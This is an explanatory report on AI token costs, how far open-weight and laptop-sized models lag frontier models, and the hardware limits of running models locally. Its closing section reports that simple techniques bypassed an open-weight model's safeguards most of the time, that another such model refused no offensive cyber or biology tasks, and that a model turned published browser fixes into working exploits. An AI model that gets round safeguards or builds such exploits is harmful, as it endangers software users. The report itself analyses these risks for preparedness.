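Using AI for more tasks adds to the bill, and so does using it for harder tasks, which take more tokens each. Choosing the newest models raises the average price per token, and it can also raise the number of tokens if those models reason at greater length.

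In some places, token use has grown by far more than prices have fallen. Hale (2026) reports in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that China used 140 trillion tokens a day by mid-2026, about 1,000 times as many as in 2024. But token counts don't show how much of the growth came from more tasks and how much from more tokens per task. A 1,000-fold increase could mean ten times as many tasks with 100 times as many tokens each, or the reverse.

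*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, just as their card spending does. The weekend share isn't rising, as it would be if agents working around the clock were taking over. People therefore still seem to start most of the work, though a single request can set off a very long run.

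The evidence that harder tasks are raising bills comes mainly from tests of the models themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer models improve on older ones mainly by completing more tasks, and doing so more reliably, rather than by using less computation on the same tasks. METR's review of ways to measure ability (2026) notes that some scores would have been almost impossible for earlier models to reach, however much was spent. Customers can therefore start paying for work they could not buy before. There is no good measure of how much this has added to ordinary bills, because Zhu's index of the price per task was too uncertain to show whether that price rose or fell.

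The effect of newer models is easier to see in prices. The average price customers pay per token doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to an index from the company Silicon Data. Fortune (2026) reported this as a doubling of spending on language models, but the index doesn't measure total spending. Zhu found that list prices at a given capability barely changed in the first half of 2026, so the average probably doubled because customers moved to more expensive models or because output tokens made up a larger share of what they bought. A new model can also shift billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month, Kharazian told Phillips.

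Companies can reverse this third cause without giving up any work that a cheaper model can do. According to Roytburg, many had begun by September 2026 to make cheaper models the default for employees, often mid-priced ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Kharazian told Phillips in November that the companies that use AI most have slowed their spending the most.

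## How long does frontier capability take to reach open models and home computers?

The falling cost of a given capability can also be expressed as the delay between a frontier model first reaching a score and a more accessible model matching it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer were six to twelve months behind the frontier.

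### What limits a home computer

A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed. Thirty billion parameters take up 60 GB at 16 bits each, which is more than any gaming graphics card can hold, but 15 GB at 4 bits each.

The model also needs working memory. In a 2025 study of consumer graphics cards, Epoch AI used the formula

memory needed = parameters + key-value cache + overhead

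It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter (including the scaling factors that compressed models store), about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 GB for overhead. By this estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 25 GB, so it is slightly too large for a 24 GB card but fits easily on a 32 GB one.

Long reasoning takes more memory. By the same study's figures, an output of 20,000 tokens needs a cache of about 16 GB, which would lower the largest model a 32 GB card can run from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion. Newer designs have eased this limit. Gemma 4 31B, for example, needs only 1.1 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens.

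A home computer usually serves one person, so memory speed limits how fast the model writes, to at most

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ gigabytes read per token

Apple's M5 Max laptop chip reads 614 GB a second from memory, so a dense model that takes up 15 GB could generate at most 41 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token could be up to ten times as fast, but would need just as much memory. These models therefore suit laptops with a lot of memory better than graphics cards with little.

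Using fewer bits per parameter lets a computer hold larger models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would take 142 GB at 4 bits each. A community version stores most of its experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8, which reduces the total to 80.8 GB, or an average of 2.3 bits per parameter. Such heavy compression lowers quality, and even 4-bit models can do noticeably worse on long tasks.

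### Six to twelve months on a gaming card

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI looked for the best open models under a size limit. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the period when Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and 40 billion after the 32 GB RTX 5090 replaced it. The newer card cost less than $2,500.

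For each of four measures, they fitted one straight line to the record scores of these small models and another to the record scores of all models. The small models' line lagged by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite that includes both tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

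Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in ordinary use may be longer than on those benchmarks. The longer delay on LM Arena fits this warning. But small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap was closing.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no update to the study. Gemma 4 31B allows a rough check. In April 2026, Google reported that it scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, just over twelve months after Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%in March 2025. The delay is shorter if another small model reached that score first. One model can't establish a trend, but this comparison gives no sign that the delay has become much shorter.

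### A laptop's score over two years

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. To qualify, a model had to fit in that memory after compression and generate at least five tokens a second.

| Date | Model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
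|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The third row is wrong by the article's own rule. People could still run Qwen 2.5 72B in March 2025, so the best score was still 16.

The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is right, since a 4.7-fold increase is 2.23 doublings, but a doubled score does not mean doubled intelligence. The doubling time depends on where the scale's zero is set, as does Bontadini and colleagues' measure of price divided by capability score. If easy questions had added 10 points to every score, the same models would have risen from 20 to 57, and the doubling time would have been 16 months.

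The rate can't continue either, because another year of doubling every 10.7 months would take the score from 47 to 102, above the index's maximum of 100. The article projects about 75 for May 2027, which is possible but doesn't follow from its rate. Its comparison with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, has the same problem, because a transistor count, unlike the index score, has a true zero and no fixed maximum.

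The series is still evidence that models improved greatly without needing more memory. The largest jump, from 14 to 33, came with a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model with 70 billion parameters had to read about 40 GB from memory for each token and generated 8 to 12 tokens a second on the laptop of the time. GPT-OSS 120B has more total parameters but only 5.1 billion active, and it generated 40 to 60 tokens a second.

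The final score probably overstates what the laptop could do, because Artificial Analysis tested full-precision models on servers. The article estimates that 4-bit compression lowers a dense model's score by 1 to 3 points, and that V4 Flash's heavier compression lowers its score by slightly more. V4 Flash led Qwen3.6 27B by only one point, so Qwen may have been the better model on an actual laptop. At 4 bits, Qwen's parameters take up only 15 GB, so a gaming card could also deliver much of the two-year gain.

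### Open-weight models of any size

Many of the best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. Storing them would require 18 of the 32 GB gaming cards, and running the model would take additional memory. A company can run such a model on rented servers, so the delay for open-weight models of any size measures how long a capability takes to become available outside its developer's control, not how long it takes to reach home computers.

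*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

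The delay depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, but the delay has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open model comes out.

An average over time avoids this problem. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier frontier models on its Capabilities Index, and found an average delay of four months. It used a lenient rule, counting the open model as caught up if it scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher raises the delay to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since late 2024.

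The choice of test can also change the apparent trend. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a line through the shrinking delay on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which reached zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, and the average delay across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's calculation still gave a delay of three months on the predicted day.

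Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, had put the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and seven months behind on simulated attacks on whole networks. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take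 a human expert about 20 hours.

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
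| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Models for one gaming card, 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

Estimates of the lag based on public tests are probably too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

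The last row measures a different delay from the others, because developers of small models lack access to closed developers' methods and also have to fit their models into limited memory. A forecast by Ahmad Osman suggests how much the memory limit adds. In a 2026 talk summarized by AI Engineer, he predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single 32 GB card by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. Since GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, the total delay there would be about two years. Osman called his forecast conservative, and the delay it implies is much longer than the one measured in 2025.

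### Will users with small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built or run on a fixed budget will eventually come close to the best ones. They imagine two developers who each start by spending $1,000 to train a model. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. A model's loss depends on the computation C used to train it:

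L = 1070 / C^0.155 + 1.7

Each year, better chips let a dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. Together, these gains increase the small developer's effective computation 3.9-fold a year, while the large developer's grows 14-fold. With these rates, the formula gives the following results.

| Years | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss above 1.7 | Large developer's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
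|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years. It then shrinks even though the large developer's budget keeps growing, because neither model can get below 1.7 and the large developer's model is already close to that limit.

Measured in time, however, the small developer falls further behind. After ten years, its model has as much effective computation as the large developer's had after 5.2 years, a delay of almost five years. After 15 years, the delay is more than seven years. The models' losses converge only because later progress barely lowers the loss.

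The outlook is better for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the model size a user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest price trend in Epoch AI's 2025 study. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget would soon be able to run the best model available. But this projection depends on prices falling at the frontier as they do for existing capabilities, and Gundlach and Lynch later found that record-holding models became more expensive to run each year.

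The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper and smaller models are catching up with the best ones. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models at any price. When the researchers compared models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, though they considered those data inconclusive. A shrinking gap on one test is also weak evidence, because the gap eventually closes on any test with a maximum score.

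The argument depends most on the assumption that loss on a fixed body of text measures what users care about. Models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in ability. Arithmetic, for example, makes up little of ordinary text, so learning it hardly changes the average loss. Reinforcement learning can also teach models skills that go beyond imitating human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both points and are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning.

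In practice, the target also keeps rising. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The steady delay of about five months in Dborin's data fits this description better than it fits convergence. But real developers also differ from the imagined ones, because makers of open-weight models can raise their budgets too.

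### Time to prepare for dangerous capabilities

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can limit who uses the model, monitor requests and withdraw it. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with enough hardware can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the consumer-card study that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

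Frontier cybersecurity capability has already reached open models to some extent. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyberattacks on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build such attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers found similar weaknesses in the previous version. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none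 of the offensive cybersecurity or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received.

The later models are often cheaper as well. AISI estimates that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker who can afford to rent servers doesn't have to wait for a version that runs on a home computer.

AISI calls the delay "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Developers may have more time than the published delays suggest, because they can start preparing when they discover a capability internally. Everyone else has less time, especially if they learn about the capability only at release. Gundlach and colleagues similarly describe a "governance window" in which a few organizations can study powerful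 models and develop safety procedures. They warn that those organizations could also use this period to accumulate power, and that rules based on training computation may miss later models that need less computation to reach the same abilities.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries that strong offensive abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. The main counterargument is that defenders will have better abilities by the time malicious users get these. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged it "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Defenders in Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If they fix the flaws that a weaker model could find,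 that model will be much less dangerous when it is released. Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on private systems without sending sensitive code to another company.

The counterargument is convincing only where fixes reach users quickly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and repaired each flaw, but an attacker could use the published fix to locate it. A stronger model would not have helped the defenders protect users unless Mozilla had also delivered the update sooner.
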